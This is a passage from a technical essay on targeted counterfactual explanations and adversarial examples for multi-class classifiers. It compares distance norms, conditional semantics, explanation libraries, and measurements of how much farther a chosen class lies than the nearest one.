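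The argument needs a continuous score, a distance that shrinks in proportion, and usable inputs all along the line. Yes-or-no features can break the last condition. Suppose that having a guarantor adds 4 points to the score and counts as a distance of 0.5. Adding a guarantor then takes the applicant with a score of 1 straight to 5, with no usable input in between. The premium point is at distance 0.5, nearer than standard terms at 0.71, so it is the ordinary counterfactual.

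The argument also fails for ℓ0, which is not a true norm because halving a change does not halve the number of features it affects. Raising only the applicant's income gives standard terms at 4 and premium terms at 7. Each change affects one feature, so both points are ordinary counterfactuals under ℓ0, and so is an income of €1 million. The premium point satisfies the definition only because a rise of €10,000 and one of €40,000 have the same size under ℓ0.

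Ties under ℓ0 are common. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) tried to list every nearest alternative for 3,755 predictions by tree-ensemble classifiers. These classifiers divide each numerical feature into a finite number of intervals, and they counted all values within an interval as one. The listing exceeded the five-minute time limit in 428 cases. In the rest, the median number of tied alternatives was 19 and the largest was 17,697.

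However, counting features doesn't always produce a tie. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a classifier that picks an outing for a friend based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on any hot day, the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. If the day is hot and the friend likes reading, the output is "beach". Changing the weather alone gives "cinema", but "mountain" requires changing both features. So D(x) is 1 and D_t(x) for "mountain" is 2.

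### Which conditionals are true?

Wachter and colleagues took their idea of a counterfactual from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) proposes that "if A, then B" is true if B is true in the possible world where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. Lewis's *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* (1981) states a version that allows for ties, in which B must be true in every closest world where A is true. To apply either rule to a classifier, one treats each input as a world, the original input as the actual world, and d as the measure of how much worlds differ. The classifier is the same in every world.

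The sentence "If the applicant had earned €50,000 and had no debt, the bank would have offered premium terms" is true under both rules. Its if-clause fixes both features, so only one input fits it, and the classifier labels that input "premium". The same sentence with an income of €500,000 is also true. A targeted counterfactual therefore always supports a true conditional about its own class, however far it is from the original input.

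Distance begins to matter when the if-clause describes the outcome. Under ℓ2, the closest input that the bank does not reject is (3.5, 1.5), which gets standard terms. So "If the bank had not rejected the applicant, it would have offered standard terms" is true, and the same sentence with "premium terms" is false. For "If the bank had offered premium terms, ...", the closest input is (5, 0). The ordinary and the targeted counterfactual are thus the closest worlds for two different if-clauses. Stalnaker allows only those differences from the actual world that the if-clause requires. Getting from (3.5, 1.5) to (5, 0) takes another €15,000 of income and €15,000 less debt, and only the "premium" if-clause requires these changes.

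Lewis and Stalnaker disagree about the ℓ0 tie. The closest inputs that the bank would not reject now include one with standard terms and one with premium terms. For Lewis, "If the bank had not rejected the applicant, it would have offered premium terms" is false, and so is the same sentence with "would not have offered". Stalnaker requires a single closest world, so he treats the tie as an unsettled choice between orderings that break it in opposite ways. Neither sentence is then definitely true or definitely false, but one of them must be true however the tie is broken. This principle is called Conditional Excluded Middle, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, it follows from Stalnaker's assumptions that a closest world exists and is unique. The two theories still agree on which conditionals are definitely true, since Lewis counts a conditional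 as true exactly when Stalnaker's rule makes it true on every way of breaking the ties.

Explanation software usually returns one point, so it has to break ties between points at the same distance, and a desired class can determine which one it returns. Under ℓ0, somebody who asks for premium terms is choosing among the ordinary counterfactuals, and the point they get is no farther away than the others.

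The assumption that a closest world exists, which Lewis calls the Limit Assumption, can fail in the loan example. The bank rejects scores below 2 but not a score of exactly 2, so for any rejection near a standard client, there is always a nearer one. In such cases, Lewis counts "If A, then B" as true if B holds in some A-world and in every A-world at least as close as that one. For the condition D_t(x) = D(x), one can compare the distances that the points approach, although there may be no nearest point to show.

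### Why rejected, and why not premium?

The philosopher Peter Lipton analysed explanations as answers to questions of the form "why P rather than Q?", and the computer scientist Tim Miller later brought this analysis into explainable AI. A rejected applicant can ask "why rejected rather than anything else?" or "why rejected rather than premium?" Work on formal explanations, which uses logic to prove statements about a classifier, often treats the first question as standard. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), for example, a contrastive explanation answers why an input did not get some other class. Amgoud and Cooper's formal definition of a query likewise includes a classifier and an input but no desired class.

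The difference affects which features count as reasons. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, Amgoud and Cooper's classifier picks the mountain. They count both the mild weather and the love of climbing as necessary reasons, because changing either one to any other value changes the decision. Somebody who asks "why the mountain rather than the beach?" needs only the weather, because the activity never affects whether the classifier picks the beach.

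In the loan example, (5, 0) is a good answer to "why not premium?" because no smaller change, as measured by ℓ2, would bring premium terms. Both parts of the change are needed, since raising income from 3 to 5 gives a score of only 3 on its own, and so does clearing the debt of 2. But (5, 0) is a poor answer to "why rejected?" because either part alone would have been enough for approval, and so would a quarter of the whole change. An applicant who thought approval required (5, 0) would overestimate the necessary change by a factor of four. Freiesleben notes that an alternative that is not the closest shows only a sufficient scenario for a different classification, not a necessary one. Here, (5, 0) is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding rejection.

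An irrelevant feature can also look like a cause, as in Freiesleben's case of the rejected woman whom the bank shows an accepted man. Suppose the bank gives premium terms only to men but ignores gender when approving loans. The nearest premium point for a rejected woman then has a higher income, no debt and "male" in place of "female". This point correctly explains why she did not get premium terms, and it gives her grounds for a complaint. If the bank used the same point to explain her rejection, the bank would wrongly suggest that a man with her finances would have got the loan.

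The claim about smaller changes is useful by itself. Statements like "even if these features changed, the outcome would stay the same" are called semifactuals. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) proves such statements about a class that the user names. In its example, a classifier correctly labels a stop sign, and the nearest other class is "No Passing", but the user is worried about "60 kph". The method chooses the pixels that most affect the change from "stop" to "60 kph", and computes bounds on the scores when each of them may change by up to ε. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for "60 kph", no such change can make the classifier output "60 kph".

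This guarantee doesn't cover "No Passing", which might still score higher than "stop" within the same limit. The test can also fail when no change within the limit would produce the named class. For example, on the line with classes A, B and C, it would fail for changes of up to 2.5, because C's score passes A's within that range even though the classifier never outputs C there.

All of this assumes that the search found the nearest point of the desired class, which the point alone doesn't prove. The applicant can check it in the loan example, because the score can rise by at most √2 (about 1.41) for each unit of ℓ2 distance. The applicant is 4 points short, so premium terms must be at least 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 away. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it makes the set of functions that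 the classifier might be using less complex, in a standard mathematical sense, than the prediction alone does. They prove that counterfactual explanations are not informative about a function known only to be differentiable, but become informative when there is a known limit on how fast the function can change, as there is for the bank's score.

### Merging the other classes

A targeted counterfactual is an ordinary counterfactual of a slightly different classifier. Merging all of the bank classifier's outputs except "premium" into "not premium" gives a classifier with two classes. The rejected applicant is "not premium", the alternatives are exactly the premium points, and the nearest alternative is (5, 0). The same construction works for every classifier and every desired class t, and D(x) for the merged classifier always equals D_t(x) for the original one.

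Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, use this construction to answer targeted questions. They illustrate it with an invented classifier that assigns a patient one of three disease types, 0, 1 or 2, from blood pressure, heart rate and a CT scan. A patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan gets type 2. To explain why the output isn't type 0, they merge types 1 and 2 into a class, "not type 0", and look for the minimal changes that move the patient out of it. A change is minimal here if no part of it would be enough on its own.

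| Change to the test results | Takes the patient out of type 2 | Takes the patient to type 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure normal | Yes | No |
| Scan negative, heart rate low | Yes | Yes |
| Heart rate low, blood pressure low or normal | Yes, but normal blood pressure alone is enough | Yes |
| Blood pressure normal, scan negative | Yes, but blood pressure alone is enough | Yes |

A normal blood pressure reading alone moves the patient from type 2 to type 1. Reaching type 0 requires two changes: a negative scan and a low heart rate, a low heart rate and blood pressure that is no longer high, or normal blood pressure and a negative scan. If distance is the number of features changed, D(x) is 1 and the distance to type 0 is 2, so no nearest type 0 point is an ordinary counterfactual of the three-type classifier. All of the nearest type 0 points are ordinary counterfactuals of the merged classifier.

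Zhang and Darwiche's example also shows that the answer depends on what "minimal" means. Changing the scan to negative and the heart rate to low is a minimal way both to leave type 2 and to reach type 0, because neither change alone alters the class. It counts as minimal even though changing only blood pressure also leaves type 2. Under this looser standard, a change aimed at a particular class can be an ordinary explanation without being the smallest change.

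Ignatiev and colleagues use the same standard. Their explanations specify which features to change, their new values, and which other features must keep their old values, so that the new class is guaranteed whatever values the remaining features take. If there were a third feature that the bank ignores, such as the number of pets, one explanation would be an income of 7 with the debt held at 2 and any number of pets. Their untargeted definition requires only that the class change, while the targeted one requires a particular class q. They suggest that the targeted version may be more useful, but their printed algorithm looks for any change of class and then sets q to the class it finds, so the user can't choose q.

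The classes other than the desired one must be merged after the classifier has decided, because adding up their probabilities first can change the result. If the desired class has a probability of 40% and two others have 30% each, the classifier outputs the desired class, but a two-class model that compares 40% with the combined 60% outputs the merged class.

The merged-classifier reply is mathematically correct, and it is a good defence of targeted counterfactuals against the charge that they are not real counterfactuals. But it doesn't make them explanations of the rejection, because the merged classifier never outputs "rejected" and puts standard clients in the same class as rejected applicants. If the bank lowered its threshold so that the applicant with a score of 1 got standard terms, the nearest premium point would still be (5, 0).

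The reply does show that being "ordinary" depends on how the bank divides up its outputs. Suppose the bank adds a fourth class, "refer", for applicants who score between 1.5 and 2, whom it sends to a member of staff. The ordinary counterfactual for the same applicant moves to (3.25, 1.75), at distance 0.35. The approval at (3.5, 1.5) is no longer an ordinary counterfactual, although the income and debt needed for approval haven't changed. D(x) changes whenever the bank splits the other classes in this way, while D_t(x) depends only on the applicant and on where the desired class lies.

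### Smallest changes and changes within a budget

Freiesleben observes that attacks differ from counterfactuals in this respect. Every targeted adversarial example is also an ordinary adversarial example if the budget ε is the same. Suppose that x′ is a targeted adversarial example for class t. The classifier assigns x′ to t, which differs from the class of x, so x′ is an alternative. It is also misclassified and less than ε away from x. An ordinary adversarial example has to meet only these three conditions, none of which depends on t.

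The converse is false. Suppose the bank was right to reject the applicant with a score of 1, and the applicant lies on the form. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, some lies bring standard terms, but none brings premium terms. With a budget of 3, some lies bring premium terms, and all of them are among the successful lies within that budget. The comparison must use the same budget for both sets because a lie of size 2.83 is not an adversarial example under a budget of 1.

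The asymmetry comes from the difference between a distance limit and a minimum distance. Whether a point lies within a budget depends on that point alone, so requiring a particular class can only reduce the number of points that qualify. Whether a point is the nearest also depends on the other candidates, and requiring a particular class can make a point the nearest by excluding closer ones. For example, all violinists who live within a mile of a school are among the people who live within a mile of it, but the nearest violinist need not be the nearest person.

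The asymmetry therefore disappears if attacks must also be as small as possible. The smallest lie that gets the applicant a loan has size 0.71, and the smallest that gets premium terms has size 2.83. The second is not a smallest successful lie, just as the premium point is not an ordinary counterfactual. In general, a smallest targeted attack is a smallest untargeted one only if the nearest misclassified point of class t is as near as the nearest misclassified point of any class. Both the targeted and untargeted versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack try to keep the distance small, but the targeted version can find a more distant point.

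The reverse holds for explanations if any alternative within ε is good enough. Every targeted explanation is then also an ordinary one, by the same proof without the requirement of misclassification. Much explanation software works to this looser standard. Ignatiev and colleagues asked three existing methods for one alternative to each of their 3,755 tree-ensemble predictions. Among the results that the classifier confirmed, DiCE changed 2.3 features on average, Growing Spheres 3.5, and Wachter and colleagues' search 20.6, while Ignatiev and colleagues' own method changed about 2. Wachter and colleagues' search does not minimise the number of features, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. But even DiCE changed more features than necessary in at least some cases. Because DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' search both require a desired class, Ignatiev and colleagues had to run them once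 for every other class in multiclass problems and keep the result that changed the fewest features.

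## Which class should the search aim at?

A person or a rule must pick the desired class before the search can start. In the example of the bank with four outputs, including "refer", the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 needs a change of 0.35 under ℓ2 to get a referral, 0.71 to get standard terms and 2.83 to get premium terms. The bank could present any of these as the counterfactual explanation. Which one helps depends on what the reader wants to do with it.

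### When the applicant or the developer chooses

If the purpose is recourse, meaning a set of actions that would turn the refusal into the decision the applicant wants, the applicant is the natural person to choose the target class, since only they know whether standard terms would be enough. The counterfactual can guide their next application and, if it includes a change of gender, support a discrimination complaint. But applicants may not know which outputs exist, and one who asks only about premium terms won't learn of the much smaller change that would avoid rejection.

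Developers often choose one favourable class as the target for everybody. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, explain a neural network that sorts people into seven weight classes, from underweight to the third level of obesity, and always aim at "normal weight". For a second network, which assesses fetal health, they aim at "normal" rather than "suspect" or "pathological". A fixed target suits medicine, where doctors and patients mostly agree on the goal. It also rules out some useless answers. For someone in the lower of the two overweight classes, a search that accepts any other class might stop at the higher one and report that gaining a few kilograms would change the result.

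Using one target class for everyone works less well when people start in different classes or want different outcomes. The next class down might be a more useful target for someone at the third level of obesity. A bank that always aims at "standard terms" has no counterfactual to offer a client who already has them and wants premium terms.

Some methods build the fixed class into the model. Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021), in *CounterNet*, train one network to output both a prediction and a counterfactual. For problems with more than two classes, they assume that the same outcome is desirable for every input. Their test predicts the type of forest from map data, and they simply made type 5 of the seven the desired one. Nobody has a stake in a forest being type 5, so the test measures whether the network can reach a given class, not whether its explanations help anyone. The part of the network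 that generates counterfactuals doesn't take a class as input, so aiming at type 3 instead would mean training it again. (Sanderson and colleagues believed GradCFA to be the first counterfactual method for more than two classes, but CounterNet had already handled seven.)

### When a rule chooses

ImageNet, a standard test collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, none of which is more favourable than the others. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) uses an image generator to alter a photograph until a classifier's output changes, and takes the target class from a similar photograph. It runs a set of reference photographs through the classifier and records the classifier's internal response to each, which is either the activations of one layer or a measure of how much each part of that layer contributed to the output. Among the reference photographs with a different predicted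 class from the original, it finds the one whose response is closest to the original's and aims at that photograph's class.

An earlier method, LDCE, picks a class whose label has a similar meaning. Motzkus and colleagues tried all three rules with LDCE's image generator and counted how often the classifier gave the altered photograph the intended class:

| Classifier | Similar label | Nearest photograph, by activations | Nearest photograph, by contributions |
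|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 85.1% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| ResNet18 | 84.6% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| ViT | 83.3% | 91.3% | 91.7% |

Changing only the rule for choosing the target class raised the success rate by 8 to 11 percentage points, about as much as one might expect from a better generator. So explanation methods are hard to compare unless they aim at the same classes. Motzkus and colleagues take the higher rates as a sign that the chosen class lies closer. That is plausible, but the average pixel change barely moved for two of the classifiers and rose by about 12% for ViT. The same study found that choosing by activations sometimes gave a class with no obvious connection to the original.

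Here the method selects the class instead of a person, and the result is mainly useful to developers who want to see which classes a model confuses and why. The result also depends on the reference set, because a class with no photograph in the set can never be selected, however close its decision region is.

A random class is a sensible target when the counterfactuals will be used as training data. Altmeyer and colleagues pick training inputs at random and search for a counterfactual for each, drawing the target class uniformly from the classes other than the predicted one. They pair each counterfactual with a real example of the target class and penalise the model during training when it scores the two differently. Over many rounds, this covers every pair of classes, including pairs that a nearest-class rule would almost never select. A random class would be nearly useless for explaining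 a decision to an individual. At the three-class bank, half of the rejected applicants would learn how to get premium terms and the other half how to get standard ones, regardless of which they wanted to know about.

The last rule accepts any class except the original. It returns an ordinary counterfactual, which shows a developer looking for fragile decisions how secure a decision is.

### Several acceptable classes, at different prices

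*Desirability Rating-Based Counterfactual (DeRaC) Framework for Complex Multi-Output Classification Problems* (2026) argues that requiring only a "different" class is too loose when there are several classes, because the others are rarely equally good. But requiring a single desired class can be too strict, because an applicant may prefer premium terms and still accept standard ones.

The algorithm in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) can solve this applicant's case exactly. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which assigns a class. In an oblique tree, one test can combine several features. The three-class bank is a small oblique tree with three leaves, which tests whether income minus debt is at least 2 and whether it is at least 5. To reach a desired class, the algorithm finds the nearest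 point within each leaf of that class and keeps the nearest of these. Each leaf's region has flat sides, so each search is a standard optimisation problem with an exact solution. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm averaged less than a second per input on every dataset.

They then extend the problem in two ways. The first allows a set of acceptable classes, and the algorithm searches all the leaves whose class is in the set. For the applicant above, the set would be "standard" and "premium". This extension keeps the search from stopping at "refer", but it ignores the preference for premium terms. A rejected applicant would always get the standard point, because standard terms are nearer on a single scale.

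The second extension gives every class y a cost L(y) of zero or more, and minimises

d(x, x′) + L(f(x′))

over all the leaves. Under ℓ1, with income and debt in units of €10,000, standard terms are at distance 1 from the rejected applicant and premium terms at distance 4. The costs are then in the same units. If premium terms cost 0, the cost of standard terms is the amount of extra change that the applicant would accept to get premium terms instead. Here are three applicants with the same finances and different preferences:

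| Cost of standard terms | Cost of rejection | Total if nothing changes | Total for standard terms | Total for premium terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 4 | Standard |
| 3.5 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 4 | Premium |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | No change |

The first applicant would accept up to €20,000 of extra change to get premium terms, but those terms require €30,000, so the search returns the standard point. The second would accept up to €35,000, so the search returns the premium point. The third row shows that the original class needs a penalty too. If the penalty for rejection is low, the best "counterfactual" is the original input.

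The costs are meaningful only relative to the distance. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's ℓ2 version squares the distance, which gives 0.5 for standard terms and 8 for premium terms. The second applicant's totals would then favour standard terms, at 4 against 8. Few applicants could state such costs unprompted. With three classes, it is simpler to show them the nearest point in each class and let them pick. Class costs are more useful when there are many classes, or when software has to return a single answer. They can be used with any classifier, not only trees, if one runs a targeted search for each class t and chooses the class with the smallest D_t(x) + L(t).

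The DeRaC framework uses a formula to set the costs when the classes are ordered. It rates each class by how many steps it is from the desired one, as a share of the whole scale. If the applicant wants premium terms, these rate 1, standard terms 0.5 and rejection 0. A point that rates above the original but below 1 is "partially valid", as standard terms would be here. The search then weighs the rating against distance. If it weighs nothing else and the rating has weight w, this amounts to a class cost of w for rejection, w/2 for standard terms and 0 for premium terms. In the ℓ1 example, the search recommends no change when w is below 2, standard terms when w is between 2 and 6, and premium terms when w is above 6.

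Such ratings assume that every step on the scale is worth the same. If the bank inserts "refer" below standard terms, the rating of standard terms rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although the terms are no better than before. The framework's experiments drew the desired outputs at random, so they test the search but not whether the ratings match what people want. The most successful search algorithm found at least a partially valid point in almost 70% of cases.

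### What the software does by default

DiCE, a library that generates several varied counterfactuals for one input, has a setting called desired_class that defaults to "opposite". That makes sense for two classes. With more, the default causes an error, and the user has to enter the number of a single class rather than a list. In DiCE's tutorial *Generating counterfactuals for multi-class classification and regression models*, which uses three species of iris, the input is a flower of species 0 with petals 1.9 cm long, and the user asks for species 2. DiCE returns flowers with petals 4.4 to 6.7 cm long.

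Searching for a set of acceptable classes therefore takes one run per class, or a wrapper that merges those classes after the classifier has decided. If the developer has access to the bank's score, a single run can cover them. DiCE accepts a desired range for models with a numerical output, and a range that starts at 2 includes both standard and premium terms.

The other library is Alibi, from the company Seldon. According to Seldon's *CF*, the manual page for its basic counterfactual method, the target_class setting takes either a class number or "other", which means any class except the original. The default is "other", so a user who doesn't choose a class gets an answer without any warning, and the counterfactual for a standard client may be a rejection. DiCE's error is less convenient but safer, because it forces the user to choose. Alibi also accepts "same", which keeps the original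 class. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest that someone whose mortgage the bank has approved could use this kind of search to look for a smaller initial payment that would still be enough.

Even when the target class is "other", Alibi's result may not be the ordinary counterfactual. The method looks for a new class with a probability close to a target, which is 1.0 by default. The manual's example allows a tolerance of 0.05, so the new class needs a probability of at least 95%. On the line with classes A, B and C, the probability of B peaks at about 58% when u = 2, so no point in B qualifies. The nearest qualifying point is in C, at about u = 5.95, although the output already changes at u = 1. A gradient search that follows B's rising probability could also stall at u = 2 and find nothing. Lowering the target probability helps.

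A second Alibi method, documented in Seldon's *CFProto*, steers the search towards a prototype, such as the average of the most similar examples in a class. By default it uses the nearest prototype of any other class, much like the rule in CoLa-DCE, but the user can give a list of classes. For a handwritten 9, the nearest prototype might be a 4, and the user can direct the search towards 7 instead. The list doesn't guarantee the class of the result, because any class except the original satisfies the method's penalty on the prediction, so users who need a 7 should check the result's class.

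### The attacker's choice

Attackers choose a class by similar rules. They can accept any wrong class, which in a perfect search means the nearest one. They can also pick a wrong class at random or aim at the least likely class, the one with the lowest score on the original image. Aiming at the least likely class leads to a gross mistake. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and mistaking one terrier for another is much less alarming than mistaking a terrier for an airliner.

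These rules can give very different results for one classifier. Suppose it labels every test image correctly, the four wrong classes lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from each image, and the budget is 2.5. With a perfect search, an attack that accepts any wrong class reduces accuracy to 0%, and an attack on a random class reduces it to 50%. If the least likely class is also the farthest, an attack on that class never succeeds, and accuracy stays at 100%. Reporting only the last figure would make a weak defence look perfect. The drop in SimBA's success rate when Tariolle and Yger aimed it at random classes fits this pattern.

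The least likely class isn't always the one that takes the largest change to the input to reach. A class that trails the original by 4 points but gains 10 on it per unit of change catches up after 0.4 units, while one that trails by 1 point and gains 1 per unit needs a whole unit. The most thorough approach is therefore to attack every wrong class and report the spread. Carlini and Wagner did this for their 2017 attack, with separate results for the easiest class, a random class and the hardest class.

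A robustness figure also needs a rule for what counts as success. Some targeted runs, like those of Gowal and colleagues, count any misclassification. A "targeted" success rate of 60% therefore measures how often attackers get the class they want only if the test required that class.

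## How much farther away is the desired class?

The definitions don't limit how much D_t(x), the distance to the desired class, can exceed D(x), the distance to the nearest other class. In the invented bank example, premium terms were four times as far from the rejected applicant as standard terms. For real classifiers, the difference has to be measured, and most measurements come from attacks on images.

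### Best, average and worst cases

Carlini and Wagner introduced an attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016, usually cited by its 2017 conference date) and reported the change needed to reach the easiest wrong class (the best case), a random one (the average case) and the hardest (the worst case). On ImageNet they sampled 100 of the wrong classes instead of trying them all. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance between the altered image and the original, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

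| Images | Classes | Best | Average | Worst | Average ÷ best | Worst ÷ best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

The spread between the best and worst cases is widest on ImageNet, which makes sense because the nearest of many classes is likely to be very near and the farthest very far. The ratios also depend heavily on the norm. On ImageNet, the worst case took 2.5 times as much change as the best case under ℓ∞, but over a hundred times as much under ℓ0 (5,200 pixels against 48). The CIFAR-10 ratios are probably a little too high because Carlini and Wagner used the first 1,000 test images, including any that the network already got wrong, and for those the best case needs no change.

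### Measurements at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, studied how the extra distance changes with the number of pixels. They took large images and shrank them to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The content stayed the same while the number of input values, n, rose from 12,288 to 480,000. They used three datasets:

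- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of meals in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, and the classes are the ten image generators that made them.

For each dataset and resolution, they built four versions of each of four network designs: one trained normally, one trained on adversarial examples, one with JPEG compression in front of it, and one with a denoiser in front of it. They ran an untargeted attack on all 16 classifiers, then took the one that was hardest to fool and attacked it again towards every class in turn.

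Their measure is the mean squared error between the altered and original images at which 90% of attacks succeed. This is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by n, so four times the error is twice the distance. Each cell below gives the targeted error divided by the untargeted error, with the ratio of distances in brackets.

| Dataset and desired class | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
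| VegSeed, hardest class | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
| Food-30, average class | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| Food-30, hardest class | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
| ResynthDB, average class | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
| ResynthDB, hardest class | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

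Reaching the average desired class took 2.2 to 3.9 times the error of an untargeted attack, and reaching the hardest class took 3.0 to 6.5 times. In distance, the average class was about 1.5 to 2.0 times as far away and the hardest about 1.7 to 2.5 times. All of these changes are small. On VegSeed at the highest resolution, an untargeted attack changed colour values by a root-mean-square of 1.7 brightness steps out of 255, compared with 2.5 for the average desired class and 3.0 for the hardest.

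Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that requiring a particular class adds only limited extra distance, and that this extra distance tends to shrink as resolution grows. The first conclusion looks right. The second is less certain, because the ratios rise between 256 and 400 pixels in five of the six rows, and on ResynthDB they end slightly higher than they started. The paper attributes this to numerical fluctuation, since the changes on ResynthDB are extremely small.

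A change of classifier could also explain it. The ResynthDB row compares three quite different classifiers, since the hardest to fool was a MobileNet at the two lowest resolutions, an EfficientNet at 256, and a network built on the image encoder CLIP at 400. The CLIP network also resizes every picture to 224 pixels a side before classifying it. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison, because a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples was the hardest to fool at all four resolutions. The average ratio there does fall steadily, from 3.56 to 2.63.

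The distance that an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, as Scionis and colleagues point out, so a ratio of two such distances can be too high or too low. Here it may be too high, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size of the untargeted attack but fixed that of the targeted one.

### Why the extra cost might vanish

The same paper contains a theorem that predicts the decline. It extends a result about untargeted attacks by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1, and the volume of a decision region is the chance that a uniformly random input lands in it. The theorem makes two assumptions:

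- Every decision region has a volume of at least V₀, where V₀ is above zero and does not depend on n.
- The probability density of each true class i never exceeds some finite number U_i, so the images of a class do not all crowd into a tiny part of the cube.

Take a random image x from class i, a desired class t and an error γ. With probability at least 1 − U_i·e^(−πnγ), either the classifier already puts x in class t, or a point of class t lies within a mean squared error of

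γ · (1 + √(ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ)))².

If γ stays fixed while n grows, the bracket shrinks to 1 and the allowance for the targeted attack approaches γ, the allowance for the untargeted attack. The paper doubles the square root for safety, which doesn't change this limit.

The proof uses a fact about cubes called concentration of measure. If a set fills at least half of the cube, the points farther than ε from it have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²), which is 4% for ε = 1 and less than 0.001% for ε = 2. This bound holds for every dimension n, even though the cube's diagonal grows with n and is 693 long when n = 480,000.

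1. In an untargeted attack, if the original class fills less than half of the cube, the others fill more than half, so the fact applies to them directly. Nearly the whole cube lies within ε = √(nγ) of some other class.
2. The region of t may be much smaller than half. Widen it by a distance ε₀ slightly above √(ln(1/V₀)/π). The widened region must fill at least half of the cube. Otherwise the rest would fill more than half, and the points farther than ε₀ from the rest would have a volume below V₀. But every point of t's region is that far from the rest, and the region has a volume of at least V₀, which is a contradiction.
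3. Widen the region by a further ε. Only a volume of e^(−πε²) now lies outside, so nearly the whole cube is within ε + ε₀ of class t.
4. Class i has a density of at most U_i, so it can place at most a share U_i·e^(−πε²) of its images in that leftover volume.

The extra distance ε₀ does not depend on n. It is 1.04 for V₀ = 1/30, roughly the distance covered by changing one colour value from fully off to fully on, and 1.48 for V₀ = 1/1,000. Since ε = √(nγ) grows with n, ε₀ becomes negligible in comparison. Shafahi and colleagues had already proved a sharper inequality for sets of any volume, which lowers the 1.04 to 0.73.

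The theorem compares two guarantees, which is weaker than comparing D_t(x) with D(x). An image may lie much closer to some other class than guaranteed, and then the true ratio can stay large however many pixels there are. The error γ also did not stay fixed in the experiments. On Food-30 it fell by a factor of more than five as the resolution rose, so the untargeted distance grew only from 2.0 to 5.2. With V₀ = 1/30, the formula gives error ratios of 2.3 at the lowest resolution and 1.4 at the highest, but the measured ratios were 3.6 and 2.6. The measured gap between the targeted and untargeted distances also widened from 1.7 to 3.2, although ε₀ is constant. The ratio fell on Food-30, but apparently for a different reason than the one in the proof.

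### Do real classifiers meet the assumptions?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend the minimum volume by noting that the m regions together fill the cube, so their average volume is 1/m, and that an accurate classifier must give every class a non-negligible share. But the average doesn't limit how small the smallest region can be. Accuracy is measured only on real images, which occupy a minute part of the cube, so a classifier's test score doesn't depend on how it divides the static in the rest. Liu and colleagues observed that random noise almost never produces one specific class, which suggests that many regions are tiny.

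With γ fixed, the extra distance in the theorem still vanishes if V₀ falls like 1/n, but not if V₀ falls exponentially, even slowly. For example, if γ is 0.0001 and each additional colour value cuts the smallest region's volume by 0.01%, the error ratio in the formula stays near 2.4 for every n.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss a classifier that can answer "don't know", for which targeted attacks can be much harder than untargeted ones. If "don't know" covers most of the cube, an untargeted attacker can still change the output by moving an image into that region. An attacker who needs one particular label has no such guarantee, because all the proper labels together may occupy only a small part of the volume.

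The bounded density fares worse, and the evidence comes from the same team. For each class, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the smallest box containing all of its images, with sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). Averaged over classes, λ rose with resolution in all three datasets:

| Dataset | λ at 32 × 32 pixels | λ at 96 × 96 pixels |
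|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 |

If a whole class fits into a volume of e^(−λn), its density must reach at least e^(λn) somewhere, so U_i grows exponentially with n. Putting this into the bound for untargeted attacks turns it into

1 − e^(n(λ − πγ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

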